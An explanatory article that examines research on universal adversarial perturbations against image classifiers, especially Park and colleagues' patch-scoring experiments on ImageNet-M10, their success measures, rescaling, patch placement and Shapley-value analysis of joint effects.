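# Which parts of a universal adversarial perturbation fool an image classifier

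## Universal perturbations and how their success is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer when added to almost any image. Researchers first described such patterns in 2016, in neural networks that sort photographs into everyday categories. The pattern is nearly invisible at its true strength, but when amplified it often looks quite different from one region to the next, which raises the question of which parts fool the classifier. The answer depends on how researchers compute the pattern and what they count as a success.

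### Classifiers, logits and perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "boat". The classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. For each image, the network computes one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities, giving label i, with logit zᵢ, a probability of exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all labels j. The label with the largest logit therefore has the largest probability, and the classifier returns it as the prediction. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A perturbation therefore changes the prediction when it makes another label's logit larger than that of the original prediction.

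An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the resulting "adversarial example" as an input whose classification the attacker can change, often with very little alteration, while people still recognise what the image shows. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the new label in advance and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The perturbations in this section come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit.

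Researchers define a "small" perturbation by limiting either its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so limiting it bounds the perturbation's total energy. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. In both cases, ε denotes the largest norm allowed.

Most early attacks were image-specific: the attacker solved a new optimisation problem for each image, and the resulting perturbation did not have to work on any other. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools the classifier on most images. This requirement is much harder to satisfy, but attacking each new image then takes much less computation, because the attacker only has to add the precomputed perturbation. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) still gives this saving as a reason for urgency, and names both convolutional networks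 and vision transformers, the two main families of image classifier, as vulnerable.

### The 2016 discovery

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for the leading classifiers of the time. They used 10,000 training images, about ten per class, from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their algorithm goes through these images one at a time and skips any whose label the current pattern already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds that change to the pattern, and brings the pattern back within the size limit. It repeats this process over the whole set until the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

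With an ℓ∞ limit of 10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, the patterns changed the predicted label of 93.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 78.3% for VGG-16. None of these images had been used to compute the patterns. For GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images changed the label of more than 30% of the validation set, although at least half of ImageNet's classes had no image among the 500. Patterns computed on one network also worked fairly well on others. The one for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks tested. Although the method did not target any particular label, most images ended up under a handful of dominant labels.

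Retraining on perturbed images made a network only somewhat harder to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network, VGG-F, for five more passes on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. The new perturbation changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining.

Later methods achieved higher fooling rates. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) lists one that reaches 97.4% on VGG-16 and 90.2% on ResNet-152. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) describes a method that came close to these rates without any training images, reaching 96.26% and 85.65% on the same two networks.

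### Computing a targeted universal perturbation

The central experiments on where a pattern's effect lies use a plainer method than the 2016 algorithm. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, fix a target label t in advance and solve

minimise over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε: E[ L(f(x + δ), t) ]

Here x is an image, δ is the perturbation, and f(x + δ) is the list of logits for the perturbed image. The subscript p is 2 or ∞, depending on the norm. L is the cross-entropy loss, which for one image equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to t. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. E is the average over images. The formula does not include the true label of x because the target is t for every image.

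An average over every possible image is out of reach, so Park and colleagues take it over a base set of K images and check the result on others. With K = 1 the problem reduces to finding an image-specific perturbation. With a large K it yields a universal one. They solve it by mini-batch projected gradient descent, a long series of small corrections to δ. Suppose that the target is "bird". In its basic form, one update goes like this:

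1. Draw a batch of images from the base set (128 or 256 in these experiments) and add the current δ to every one of them.
2. Run the perturbed images through the network, work out each one's cross-entropy loss for "bird", and take the average.
3. Compute the gradient g of that average with respect to δ. It has one entry for each pixel and colour channel, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that entry of δ rises. The network's weights stay fixed.
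4. Step against the gradient: δ′ = δ − ηg, where η is the learning rate (2.0 in these experiments).
5. Project δ′ back inside the size limit. For ℓ2, if the norm of δ′ exceeds ε, multiply the whole pattern by ε/‖δ′‖₂. For ℓ∞, cut off any entry above ε or below −ε.

The projected pattern is the starting point for the next batch. (Some versions rescale the gradient, or keep only its sign, before taking the step.)

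In step 3, the derivative of a single image's loss with respect to the logit of any label other than "bird" is that label's current probability. For the "bird" logit, it is the probability of "bird" minus one. The update therefore pushes the "bird" logit up and the others down, with the strongest push on the most probable of them. An image that the network already classifies as "bird" with near certainty adds almost nothing to the gradient, so the next update depends mostly on the images that it doesn't yet classify that way. Because all the images share one δ, a pixel change that raises the "bird" logit on one photograph and lowers it on another tends to cancel out in the average. Changes that help across the base set build up over many updates.

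Park and colleagues got patterns of similar quality with a range of learning rates and batch sizes, provided that the initial learning rate was not extreme and the optimisation ran long enough. They allowed up to 100 passes through the base set, but about five seemed to suffice when the base set was the entire training set. Other algorithms may well produce stronger attacks, but Park and colleagues wanted to compare universal perturbations with image-specific ones (which they call "standard"). They computed both by projected gradient descent, so universality is the main difference between them.

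### Two measures of success

The natural score for a targeted perturbation δ is its attack success rate, the share of test images that the classifier assigns to the target label t when δ is added. This is the probability that C(x + δ) = t, where C(x) is the predicted label for image x. Work on untargeted perturbations, including the 2016 paper, mostly reports the fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label changes to any other label, or the probability that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x). The attack success rate doesn't depend on the original prediction, so it can include images that the classifier already assigned to the target.

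An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A classifier correctly labels all 1,000 test images, 100 for each of ten labels, and the target is again "bird".

| What the perturbation does | Attack success rate | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0% |
| Sends every image to "bird" | 100% | 90% |
| Sends each image to a random wrong label | about 10% | 100% |

A perturbation that does nothing scores 10% because the 100 photographs of birds count as successes. Park and colleagues therefore treat 10% as chance level on a balanced ten-class task. A perturbation can score lower if it drives even the bird photographs away from "bird". The bottom row matters more when testing fragments of a perturbation. A fragment with an attack success rate of 10% may have no effect, or it may ruin the classifier's accuracy without steering its predictions towards the target, and we cannot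 distinguish these cases from the attack success rate alone.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, remove the offset by leaving images of the target class out of the count. If those images keep their label and there are ten balanced classes, a perturbation that sends a share r of the other images to the target class has an attack success rate of 0.1 + 0.9r when all images are counted. A rate of 55% therefore means that half of the other images are classified as the target, and a rate of 20% means that only about 11% are. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the offset is 0.1% and the correction hardly matters.

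A measure's name does not reliably show which version a paper uses, so comparing percentages from different papers requires checking their formulas. The "targeted fooling ratio" of Zhang and colleagues includes images from the target class, as does the attack success rate of Park and colleagues, but the "targeted fooling rate" of Weng and colleagues excludes them. The definition of the plain fooling rate also varies. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on object recognition in radar images, counts only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack, and requires the new label to be wrong.

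### The main test bed

Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ImageNet-M10, a ten-label task in which each label combines six ImageNet classes. The labels are dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, feline, truck, fruit, fungus and boat. ImageNet has many more classes of some things than of others, so using six per label keeps the task balanced, and the 10% baseline depends on that balance. The dataset comes with the Python library robustness, whose guide *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* shows how to load it from ImageNet's training and validation folders. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if those serve as the test set, there are 300 images per label and 3,000 in all, and one percentage point of attack success rate equals 30 images.

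The classifier is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network often used in such experiments. It labels 95.7% of unaltered test images correctly. It has no special protection against attacks, and image-specific attacks reduce its accuracy to below 1%.

The size limits are ε = 6.0 for ℓ2 perturbations and ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ perturbations, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. At the usual input size for this network, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, an image has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 perturbation of norm 6.0, spread evenly, would change each value by about 0.015, or roughly 4/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changed every value by the full 8/255 would have an ℓ2 norm of about 12, twice the ℓ2 limit. However, an ℓ∞ perturbation can't change any value by more than 8/255, while an ℓ2 perturbation can make larger changes if it concentrates them in a few places.

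Park and colleagues report that, at these limits, a universal perturbation succeeds on only a fraction of the training images, while image-specific perturbations of the same size succeed on all of them. They set no threshold that this fraction must pass for a perturbation to count as universal, and say that the threshold depends on the context.

The attack success rate measures the combined effect of some 150,000 pixel changes, so it doesn't show which of them fool the classifier. The optimisation adjusts all of them together, and its formula doesn't require every region to contribute. A pattern with a high success rate might get nearly all of it from one corner, or it might fail if any large piece is removed.

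## Cutting the perturbation into patches and scoring each one

To find out which parts of a targeted universal perturbation fool the classifier, Park and colleagues cut small squares out of it and tested each one alone. They then enlarged the squares to see whether a person could make out the target class in the effective ones. Under both size limits, the patches that looked most like the target class had much higher attack success rates than the others. How much this proves depends on how they compared faint patches with strong ones, and on who judged what the patches looked like.

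### The test, step by step

Suppose again that the target is "bird", and that the perturbation is finished. The test then goes like this:

1. Choose 64 positions at random and mark out a patch of 80 by 80 pixels at each.
2. Take one patch and set the rest of the perturbation to zero.
3. If the perturbation was built under an ℓ2 limit, multiply the patch by a constant that brings its norm up to that of the highest-norm patch among the 64.
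4. Add the patch to every test image, run the classifier, and record the share of images that it labels "bird".
5. Do the same for the other 63 patches, and rank all 64 by score.
6. Magnify the patches and look for birds in them.

Before any rescaling, the isolated patch score of a region R is

s(R) = P( C(x + m_R·δ) = t )

Here m_R is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch R and 0 elsewhere, and it multiplies the perturbation δ entry by entry. If R is the whole image, s(R) is the ordinary attack success rate. The test needs no gradients or retraining. Scoring 64 patches on 3,000 test images takes 192,000 runs of the classifier.

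On ImageNet-M10, a patch that does nothing scores about 10%, the same baseline as for a whole perturbation. With 3,000 test images, the standard error of a score is at most 0.9 percentage points, so a gap of five or ten points between two patches is unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

Park and colleagues publish the results as pictures. Each target class has a row showing the whole perturbation, its three highest-scoring patches and its two lowest-scoring ones, with the score printed above each patch. Their text doesn't give average scores for recognisable and unrecognisable patches, a correlation between recognisability and score, or an estimate of how much of the whole perturbation's success the best patch keeps.

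That last omission matters because they also claim that most of the perturbation's signal comes from its most visually meaningful regions. Ranking the patches can't establish this. For example, a perturbation might succeed on 80% of images, against a baseline of 10%, while its best patch scores 30% alone and every other patch scores 12%. The best patch ranks far above the others, but it beats the baseline by only 20 percentage points, less than a third of the whole perturbation's 70. Supporting "most" would require comparing the best patches with the whole perturbation, class by class.

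### Bringing the ℓ2 patches to the same norm

The third step answers the objection that the classifier may simply react to the strongest part of the perturbation, whatever it looks like. In an ℓ2 perturbation the patches differ widely in norm, and Park and colleagues report that the low-scoring ones have much smaller norms. The patches with the largest norms would also be the easiest to see under magnification, so norm alone could explain why the patches that look like a bird also push the classifier toward "bird".

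*Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (2021) studies patches, which are visible stickers confined to part of the image. These patches usually produce feature vectors with very large norms deep inside convolutional networks. Adding a layer that caps the norm made several networks harder to fool, which is some evidence that the large norm is part of how the attack works.

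Energy alone, though, poorly explains why a whole universal perturbation fools a network. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) compares a universal perturbation with a random vector on photographs from VOC2012, a much smaller dataset than ImageNet. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 40% of the validation images at an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. The random vector needed a norm of 10,000, or 25 times the energy, to reach the same rate. (If pixel values there ran from 0 to 255, a norm of 2,000 corresponds to about 7.8 on the scale where Park's limit is 6.0.) The comparison tested whole patterns and measured untargeted success, so it doesn't show what happens when the energy is concentrated in one small square.

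Park and colleagues deal with the objection by giving all the patches the same norm. Let N be the largest ℓ2 norm among the 64 patches. They multiply each patch R by

a_R = N / ‖m_R·δ‖₂

and score the result. Say that the strongest patch holds half of the perturbation's squared norm and a faint one holds 2%. With a total norm of 6.0, the two patches have norms of about 4.2 and 0.85, so the faint one gets a factor of 5. Every pixel change in it becomes five times as large. The rescaled patch is still within the overall ℓ2 limit, since its norm is no greater than that of a piece of the original perturbation.

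After rescaling, the score no longer describes the patch as it appeared in the perturbation. A region might score well at five times its original strength but contribute almost nothing at its original strength. Rescaled scores therefore compare how effective the patterns are at equal energy. Finding which regions of this particular perturbation fool the classifier also requires the scores without rescaling. The scaling factor also depends on which 64 positions are drawn. If another draw includes a patch with a higher norm, every other patch gets a larger multiplier and may score differently.

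Rescaling is the harder test of the claim about recognisable regions, because it gives the faint patches more energy than the optimisation gave them. The recognisable patches still scored higher. In a separate experiment on patches from one "bird" perturbation, the more recognisable patches also scored higher across a range of strengths.

Patches with equal norm can still differ in other ways. A patch with all its energy in a small blob has much higher peaks than one with the same energy spread evenly, and a classifier may well respond to peaks. A useful control would be to run the same test on a patch of random noise with norm N. Its score would directly measure the effect of that amount of energy. Park and colleagues report no such control.

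Unequal patch norms are hardly a problem under an ℓ∞ limit. An 80-by-80 patch has 19,200 values across three colour channels, and if all of them are at the limit of 8/255, its ℓ2 norm is about 4.3. Park and colleagues found that ℓ∞ patches all have similar norms, and say in a footnote that they therefore did not rescale them. In the caption of their main figure, they describe patches as "normalized" without making an exception for ℓ∞, but this makes little difference when the norms are so similar. It matters more that they don't mention rescaling in the captions of the fuller, class-by-class figures, because this leaves it unclear whether the ℓ2 scores printed there come from rescaled patches.

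The ℓ∞ results are therefore the more convincing half of the experiment. The ℓ∞ patches were tested at close to their original strength and with nearly equal energy, and the recognisable ones still scored much higher.

### How often each part of the image gets tested

Park and colleagues say they chose the patches at random, but they don't give the rule they used or the input size. If the input is the usual 224 by 224 pixels, one patch covers 6,400 of 50,176 pixels, or 12.8% of the area, and the areas of the 64 patches total about eight times that of the image.

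Randomly placed patches don't cover the image evenly. If a patch must lie wholly inside the image, its left edge can start in any of 145 columns and its top edge in any of 145 rows, which makes 21,025 possible positions. A pixel at the centre falls inside the patch for 80 of those columns and 80 of those rows, so if every position is equally likely, the chance that a random patch contains it is (80/145)², or about 30%. Only one position covers the pixel in the top left corner.

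| Pixel | Chance that one patch contains it | Expected number of the 64 patches that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 30.4% | 19.5 |
| In row 21 and column 21 | 2.1% | 1.3 |
| In the middle of one edge | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| In a corner | 0.005% | 0.003 |

On average, the 64 patches leave roughly a tenth of the image's area uncovered, mostly in a thin strip along the border.

This affects whole features more than single pixels, because a bird's head cut in half may be neither recognisable nor effective. If a head 40 pixels across is at the centre of the perturbation, about five of the 64 patches contain all of it. If it starts 20 pixels in from the top and left edges, the expected number falls to 1.3, and there is about a one-in-four chance that no patch contains all of it. If it is right in the corner, almost certainly no patch will. The test can therefore miss an effective region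 near the border, and a class's best score could be low only because its clearest feature is there.

Other placement rules would change these figures. If patches could run off one side of the image and continue on the opposite side, every pixel would have the same 12.8% chance. Park and colleagues wrap whole perturbations this way when they shift them, but they don't mention doing so for the patch test.

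The patches also overlap a lot. A 224-pixel square fits at most four 80-pixel squares without overlap, and under the uniform rule about 63% of all pairs of patches share some pixels, so the 64 scores are far from independent. The three top patches in a row may well be slightly different crops of the same bird's head, and Park and colleagues describe no rule to prevent this. Such near-duplicates add little evidence about whether effective patches look like the target, but they do no harm there. They are a bigger problem for estimating how many separate regions are effective.

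A patch's position also affects its score in another way. The test zeroes the rest of the perturbation without moving the patch, so a patch from the middle lands on the middle of each photograph, which is often where the dog or the truck is. There it may hide part of the object's evidence as well as add evidence for "bird". Location can also matter for visible confined perturbations. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes PatchMap, a dataset built by pasting such perturbations onto 50,000 ImageNet photographs in three sizes, at positions two pixels apart. The resulting maps have stable hot spots. Choosing the location using an automatic outline of the objects in the photograph raised the attack success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed locations.

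Faint patches may be less sensitive to location than visible stickers, which cover what lies beneath them. Still, with differences of that size, it would be worth pasting each of the 64 patches at several locations and averaging the scores, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of its location.

### Fixed grids and other patch sizes

A fixed grid would remove the uneven coverage. Placing 80-pixel patches every 16 pixels gives ten positions along each axis, or 100 patches, which together cover every pixel of a 224-pixel image. This takes 300,000 runs of the classifier instead of 192,000, which is easily manageable. A grid also makes it easy to draw the scores as a map and to compare the same region across classes.

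The image can also be divided exactly into tiles that don't overlap, either 16 tiles of 56 pixels on a side or 49 tiles of 32, so that each pixel counts once. But the borders between tiles are always in the same places. If a bird's head straddles the point where four tiles meet, no tile contains all of it, and the most effective region in the pattern may look like four mediocre ones. Random positions avoid always cutting the pattern in the same places, which is a fair reason to use them for a first look.

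Patch size matters at least as much as placement, and Park and colleagues report only one size. Larger patches contain more of the pattern and will tend to score higher, but they locate the effect less precisely. Smaller patches may miss the effect altogether, because an attack succeeds on an image only once the target's logit exceeds all the others.

Suppose the "dog" logit for a photograph of a dog is 5 points ahead of "bird", with every other label further behind. Suppose also that each half of a recognisable head narrows the gap by 3 points and that the two effects add up. A small patch with only one half leaves "dog" 2 points ahead and counts as a failure, while a patch with both halves puts "bird" 1 point ahead and counts as a success. Judged by the small patches' success rate on this photograph, neither half would appear to have any effect. Recording the change in the logits as well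 would reveal the partial effects.

Rescaling patches to the same ℓ2 norm also makes different sizes harder to compare. A 40-pixel patch has a quarter of the area of an 80-pixel one, so at equal norm its typical pixel change is twice as large. A difference in score could then come from the content, the area or the higher contrast. An experiment with several sizes would have to report scores at the original strength too.

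A low score also doesn't prove that a patch is in a poor location for an attack. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) computed image-specific perturbations confined to chosen regions of ImageNet photographs, and on average 76% of the resulting adversarial examples still transferred from one model to another. A limited region can thus hold an effective attack when the optimisation is restricted to it. In the patch test, the optimisation could use the whole image, so a low-scoring corner may be a good location that it didn't have to use. A low-scoring patch may also contribute to the full perturbation, but only in combination with other parts.

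### Judging the patches by eye

The last step is the weakest, because Park and colleagues inspected the patches themselves and describe no outside raters or blinding. Anyone who knows that the target is "bird" and sees a high score printed above a patch will find it easier to see a beak in it. Readers judge the published rows of pictures under the same conditions.

The selection of patches also limits what the pictures can prove. Each row contains five of the 64 patches, chosen by score. The pictures can show that the highest-scoring patches are recognisable and the lowest-scoring ones are not, but they can't show whether recognisable patches generally score high. A clear bird's head ranked 30th or a meaningless texture ranked fourth would count most against that claim, but neither would appear.

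The perturbation is nearly invisible at its true strength, so for all their pictures Park and colleagues clip values more than three standard deviations from zero, then stretch the remaining range to fill that of a normal image. They take the standard deviation over all pixels and colour channels. On this common scale, a faint region of an ℓ2 perturbation appears nearly flat grey, and it might look meaningless only because its contrast is low. Rescaling a patch before displaying it would help, but they don't specify whether they rescaled the pictured patches before or after magnifying them. This is another reason to put more weight on the ℓ∞ patches, where the low-scoring regions have plenty of energy and still don't look like the target.

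The sixth step could be improved with little effort. People would see all 64 patches for each class in random order, at equal contrast and without scores, and choose one of the ten labels for each patch. The rank correlation between the share of people who pick the target and the isolated patch score would then replace an impression with a number. The responses would also reveal patches that people recognise as the wrong class.

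### One dataset

Park and colleagues ran the patch test only on ImageNet-M10. They also computed perturbations for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten classes, but skipped the test there because the recognisable part already seemed to take up most of the pattern. That reason is sensible, but it also means that the idea of a few effective regions in a largely ineffective pattern may not apply to small images.

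The pictures for full ImageNet, and for a different network, VGG11, show whole perturbations without patch scores. The full-ImageNet pictures come from classes hand-picked for having the most striking patterns, so they aren't a fair sample even of what such perturbations look like.

Using 1,000 labels instead of ten could change the scores considerably. ImageNet-M10 groups six kinds of bird under one "bird" label, so a patch with a vaguely bird-like head only has to make the classifier choose "bird" over nine very different labels. Full ImageNet has separate labels for dozens of other birds, so a patch aimed at one species might make the classifier label many photographs as a similar species, and each of these would count as a failure.

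The baseline would also fall, from 10% to 0.1%. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019), random perturbations reached the chosen target on less than 1% of images in every case tested. Raw patch scores from the two datasets would not be comparable, because a patch that scored 10% on full ImageNet would be clearly effective, while an empty patch scores 10% on ImageNet-M10.

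Nobody seems to have repeated the test on full ImageNet or on vision transformers as of 2026, though a small repetition inside a paper on another subject could easily go unnoticed. Vision transformers would be especially useful to test because most of them first divide the image into a fixed grid of small squares. A randomly placed patch would cover some squares completely and others only partly, so its score could depend on how it lines up with the grid, which can't be seen in the ResNet-18 results.

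## Weak patches, size limits and joint effects

The low-scoring patches of an ℓ2 perturbation are faint, but those of an ℓ∞ perturbation have about the same magnitude as the highest-scoring ones. The size limit explains why the optimisation leaves such low-scoring patches in place, but not whether they help fool the classifier. When Park and colleagues removed them, the attack got weaker, so a patch's score in isolation can understate its contribution to the full perturbation.

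### A shared budget or an allowance for each pixel

Suppose we cut an ℓ2 perturbation into regions R₁ to Rₘ that cover the image without overlapping. The squared norm is a sum over pixel values, so the regions' squared norms add up to that of the whole perturbation:

‖δ_R₁‖² + … + ‖δ_Rₘ‖² = ‖δ‖² ≤ ε²

With ε = 6.0, the squared norms of the regions can add up to at most 36. If a perturbation at this limit is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, an 80-by-80 patch covers 12.8% of the area and has a squared norm of 4.6, or a norm of about 2.14. The patch can have a larger norm only if the rest of the image has a smaller one.

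An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 bounds each pixel value independently, so every 80-by-80 patch can reach an ℓ2 norm of about 4.35 at the same time. The ℓ2 limit instead caps the squared norm of the whole perturbation at 36. A patch with a norm of 4.35 uses 18.9 of that, more than half, so two non-overlapping patches cannot both be that strong.

The type of size limit affects how a single small step changes the pattern. Let g be the gradient of the average loss. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, the perturbation that lowers the loss fastest is −εg/‖g‖₂, which changes each pixel in proportion to its effect on the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best perturbation changes every pixel value by the full ε, and the gradient determines only whether each value goes up or down. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, describe the same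 difference in the usual attack updates, which normalise the gradient for ℓ2 and keep only its sign for ℓ∞.

Suppose the loss is ten times as sensitive to pixels in one region as to background pixels. The ℓ2 step then changes each background pixel a tenth as much as a pixel in that region, so each background pixel contributes a hundredth as much to the squared norm. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount.

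Projection widens the difference over many updates. Under ℓ2, it shrinks the whole pattern, so a region that the gradient doesn't reinforce gets fainter each time. Under ℓ∞, a region with little effect keeps its pattern, and even a weak but consistent gradient can eventually push it to full strength.

Park and colleagues give much the same explanation, and their pictures fit it. The ℓ∞ perturbations contain recognisable patterns like those in the ℓ2 ones, but the remaining regions have far more energy and a different texture. Strength is therefore a rough guide to where an ℓ2 perturbation has its effect, but a poor guide for an ℓ∞ perturbation.

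### Removing and replacing the weak patches

Park and colleagues tested whether the strong but low-scoring ℓ∞ patches serve any purpose by setting them to zero in finished perturbations or overwriting them with copies of the highest-scoring patches. The attack success rate was highest with the original patches in place. The researchers suggest that these patches interact non-linearly with the rest of the perturbation and make it slightly more effective.

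The evidence for this is limited. The paper describes the test in a few sentences and doesn't give success rates or the number of patches or target classes. Zeroing a low-scoring patch also zeroes part of any high-scoring patch that overlaps it, and the paper doesn't mention any step to prevent this.

The optimisation adjusted every pixel to lower the average loss with all the other pixels in place. Zeroing a large area of the perturbation should therefore usually raise the loss again, even if the perturbation consists of separate patches that contribute independently.

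A copy of a bird's head scores well alone, but replacing a weak patch with one could still lower the total for several reasons. The second head may be mostly redundant, because if the first already makes the classifier label a photograph "bird", that photograph can't count twice. The copy also erases whatever the weak patch contributed. And it may fit badly with the neighbouring patches, creating abrupt edges where the pattern used to continue smoothly. Lack of energy is an unlikely reason.

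Replacing a weak patch with random noise of the same norm would show whether its particular pattern matters. Zeroing the patch and then optimising the remaining pixels again would show whether they can compensate for its loss. If they can, the finished perturbation depends on the patch, but an attack on this classifier can succeed without perturbing that part of the image.

### Scores that don't add up

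We can ask whether a region fools the classifier alone, how much the attack weakens without it, or how much it contributes on average across all combinations of regions. This average contribution is called the Shapley value, after a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts methods for explaining a model by how they remove its inputs, and lists these three measures as separate ways to summarise an input's influence.

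An invented perturbation with two regions, A and B, shows how far apart the answers can be. On a balanced ten-class task, its attack success rates are:

| Regions added to the images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.60 |

Alone, A adds 0.30 to the rate and B adds nothing. Removing A from the whole perturbation lowers the rate by 0.50, from 0.60 to 0.10, and removing B lowers it by 0.20. A region's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the regions. With two regions, there are two orders. A adds 0.30 if it goes first and 0.50 if it goes second, so its value is 0.40. B adds nothing if it goes first and 0.20 if it goes second, so its value is 0.10.

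| Measure | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Loss on removal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The whole perturbation gains 0.50 over the baseline, but 0.20 of that gain appears only when both regions are present. The isolated gains add up to less than 0.50 because they leave out this joint effect, and the removal losses add up to more because they count it once for each region. The Shapley values split it equally between the regions, and B's Shapley value of 0.10 comes entirely from its half.

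Joint effects can also be negative. If A and B were two copies of the same bird's head, each might reach 0.40 alone while the pair reached only 0.50. Each head would then gain 0.30 alone, but removing either one from the pair would lower the result by only 0.10, so each would have a Shapley value of 0.20. The isolated gains would add up to 0.60, while the pair would gain only 0.40.

A joint effect in the success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the network combines the two regions in any special way. Suppose that on every photograph A raises the "bird" logit by 4 points relative to its strongest rival, that B raises it by 1, and that the two effects simply add. Suppose also that the photographs start out as follows:

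| "Bird" logit before the attack | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Already the largest | 10% |
| Behind by 1 to 4 points | 30% |
| Behind by 4 to 5 points | 20% |
| Behind by more than 5 points | 40% |

A alone fools the classifier on the second group, B alone fools it on no additional images, and together they fool it on the second and third groups. The success rate is 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.60 with both, as in the first example. B adds 1 logit point whether or not A is present.

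Park and colleagues' removal result doesn't by itself show that the network processes the patches jointly. A weak patch may change the label to "bird" only in photographs that the stronger patches have already brought close to that label. Measuring the logits would show whether this is the case.

With more than two regions, the joint effect of two of them can depend on which others are present. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculate a pair's joint effect for each combination of the remaining regions, then average the results to get the pair's interaction. They show that the payoff lost by removing a region minus the payoff gained by using it alone, summed over all regions, equals the sum of these interactions with each pair counted twice. For a single region, the difference equals the sum of its interactions with every other region. Their payoff is the rise in the classifier's loss on one image,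 but the algebra works for any payoff, including the attack success rate.

A quick first test for joint effects is to compare how much each part of a universal perturbation raises the success rate alone with how much the rate falls when that part is removed. If we divide the perturbation into 16 tiles, we need only 34 success rates: one for each tile alone, one with each tile removed, one for the whole perturbation and one for the clean images. On 3,000 test images, that takes 102,000 runs of the classifier. A tile that adds little alone but causes a large drop when removed must have positive interactions overall. The test doesn't show which other tiles are involved, and positive and negative interactions may cancel.

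Zhang, Wang and colleagues also derive a second-order approximation of the interaction between two pixel changes δₐ and δ_b. It is δₐHₐ_bδ_b, where Hₐ_b measures how much a change at one pixel alters the slope of the loss at the other. Under this approximation, making one change ten times smaller makes the interaction ten times smaller. A faint region of an ℓ2 perturbation will therefore tend to have weak joint effects, while an equally unpromising region of an ℓ∞ perturbation can have stronger ones because its pixel changes stay at full strength. The approximation applies to the loss and may be poor for large changes, but it is consistent with the low-scoring ℓ∞ patches having some use.

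Optimising a perturbation over many steps may further strengthen joint effects. Under several simplifying assumptions, Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that attacks with many steps produce larger total interactions than single-step attacks. Later steps depend on changes that earlier steps made elsewhere in the image. The proof covers untargeted, image-specific attacks. Universal perturbations are also optimised over many steps, but averaging over a base set may remove interactions that occur on only a few photographs.

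Some evidence suggests that attacks on single images work largely through such combinations. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions, which are joint effects between parts of the input that depend on many other parts being present. These may not match the interactions between parts of a perturbation. But if universal perturbations behave similarly, testing a patch alone would miss much of the effect, because it removes the rest of the pattern.

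### Dividing the cost of an attack among regions

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley values to locate the effect of targeted, image-specific perturbations. Its regional measure is based on how small a perturbation can be and still succeed. The image is divided into an L × L grid, and each region is treated as a player in the Shapley calculation. The main experiments use L = 8, which gives 64 regions.

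For any set S of regions, cost(S) is the norm of the perturbation that the attack finds when it may change only the pixels in S. Each set requires a new attack, so the pattern inside a region can differ from one set to the next. The Shapley value of region R is then

φ(R) = (1/L²) · Σ [cost(S) − cost(S ∪ {R})] / C(L² − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out R, |S| is the number of regions in S, and C(L² − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In words, we take the average saving from adding R to sets of each size, from 0 to 63 other regions, and then average those 64 averages. (The printed formula subtracts the costs the other way round, but the published maps show savings as positive.)

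Suppose the attack needs a norm of 10 with neither region A nor region B, 6 with only A, 9 with only B and 5 with both. Adding A lowers the required norm by 4 whether it is added before or after B, and adding B lowers it by 1 in either order. Their values are therefore 4 and 1, which add up to the total reduction of 5.

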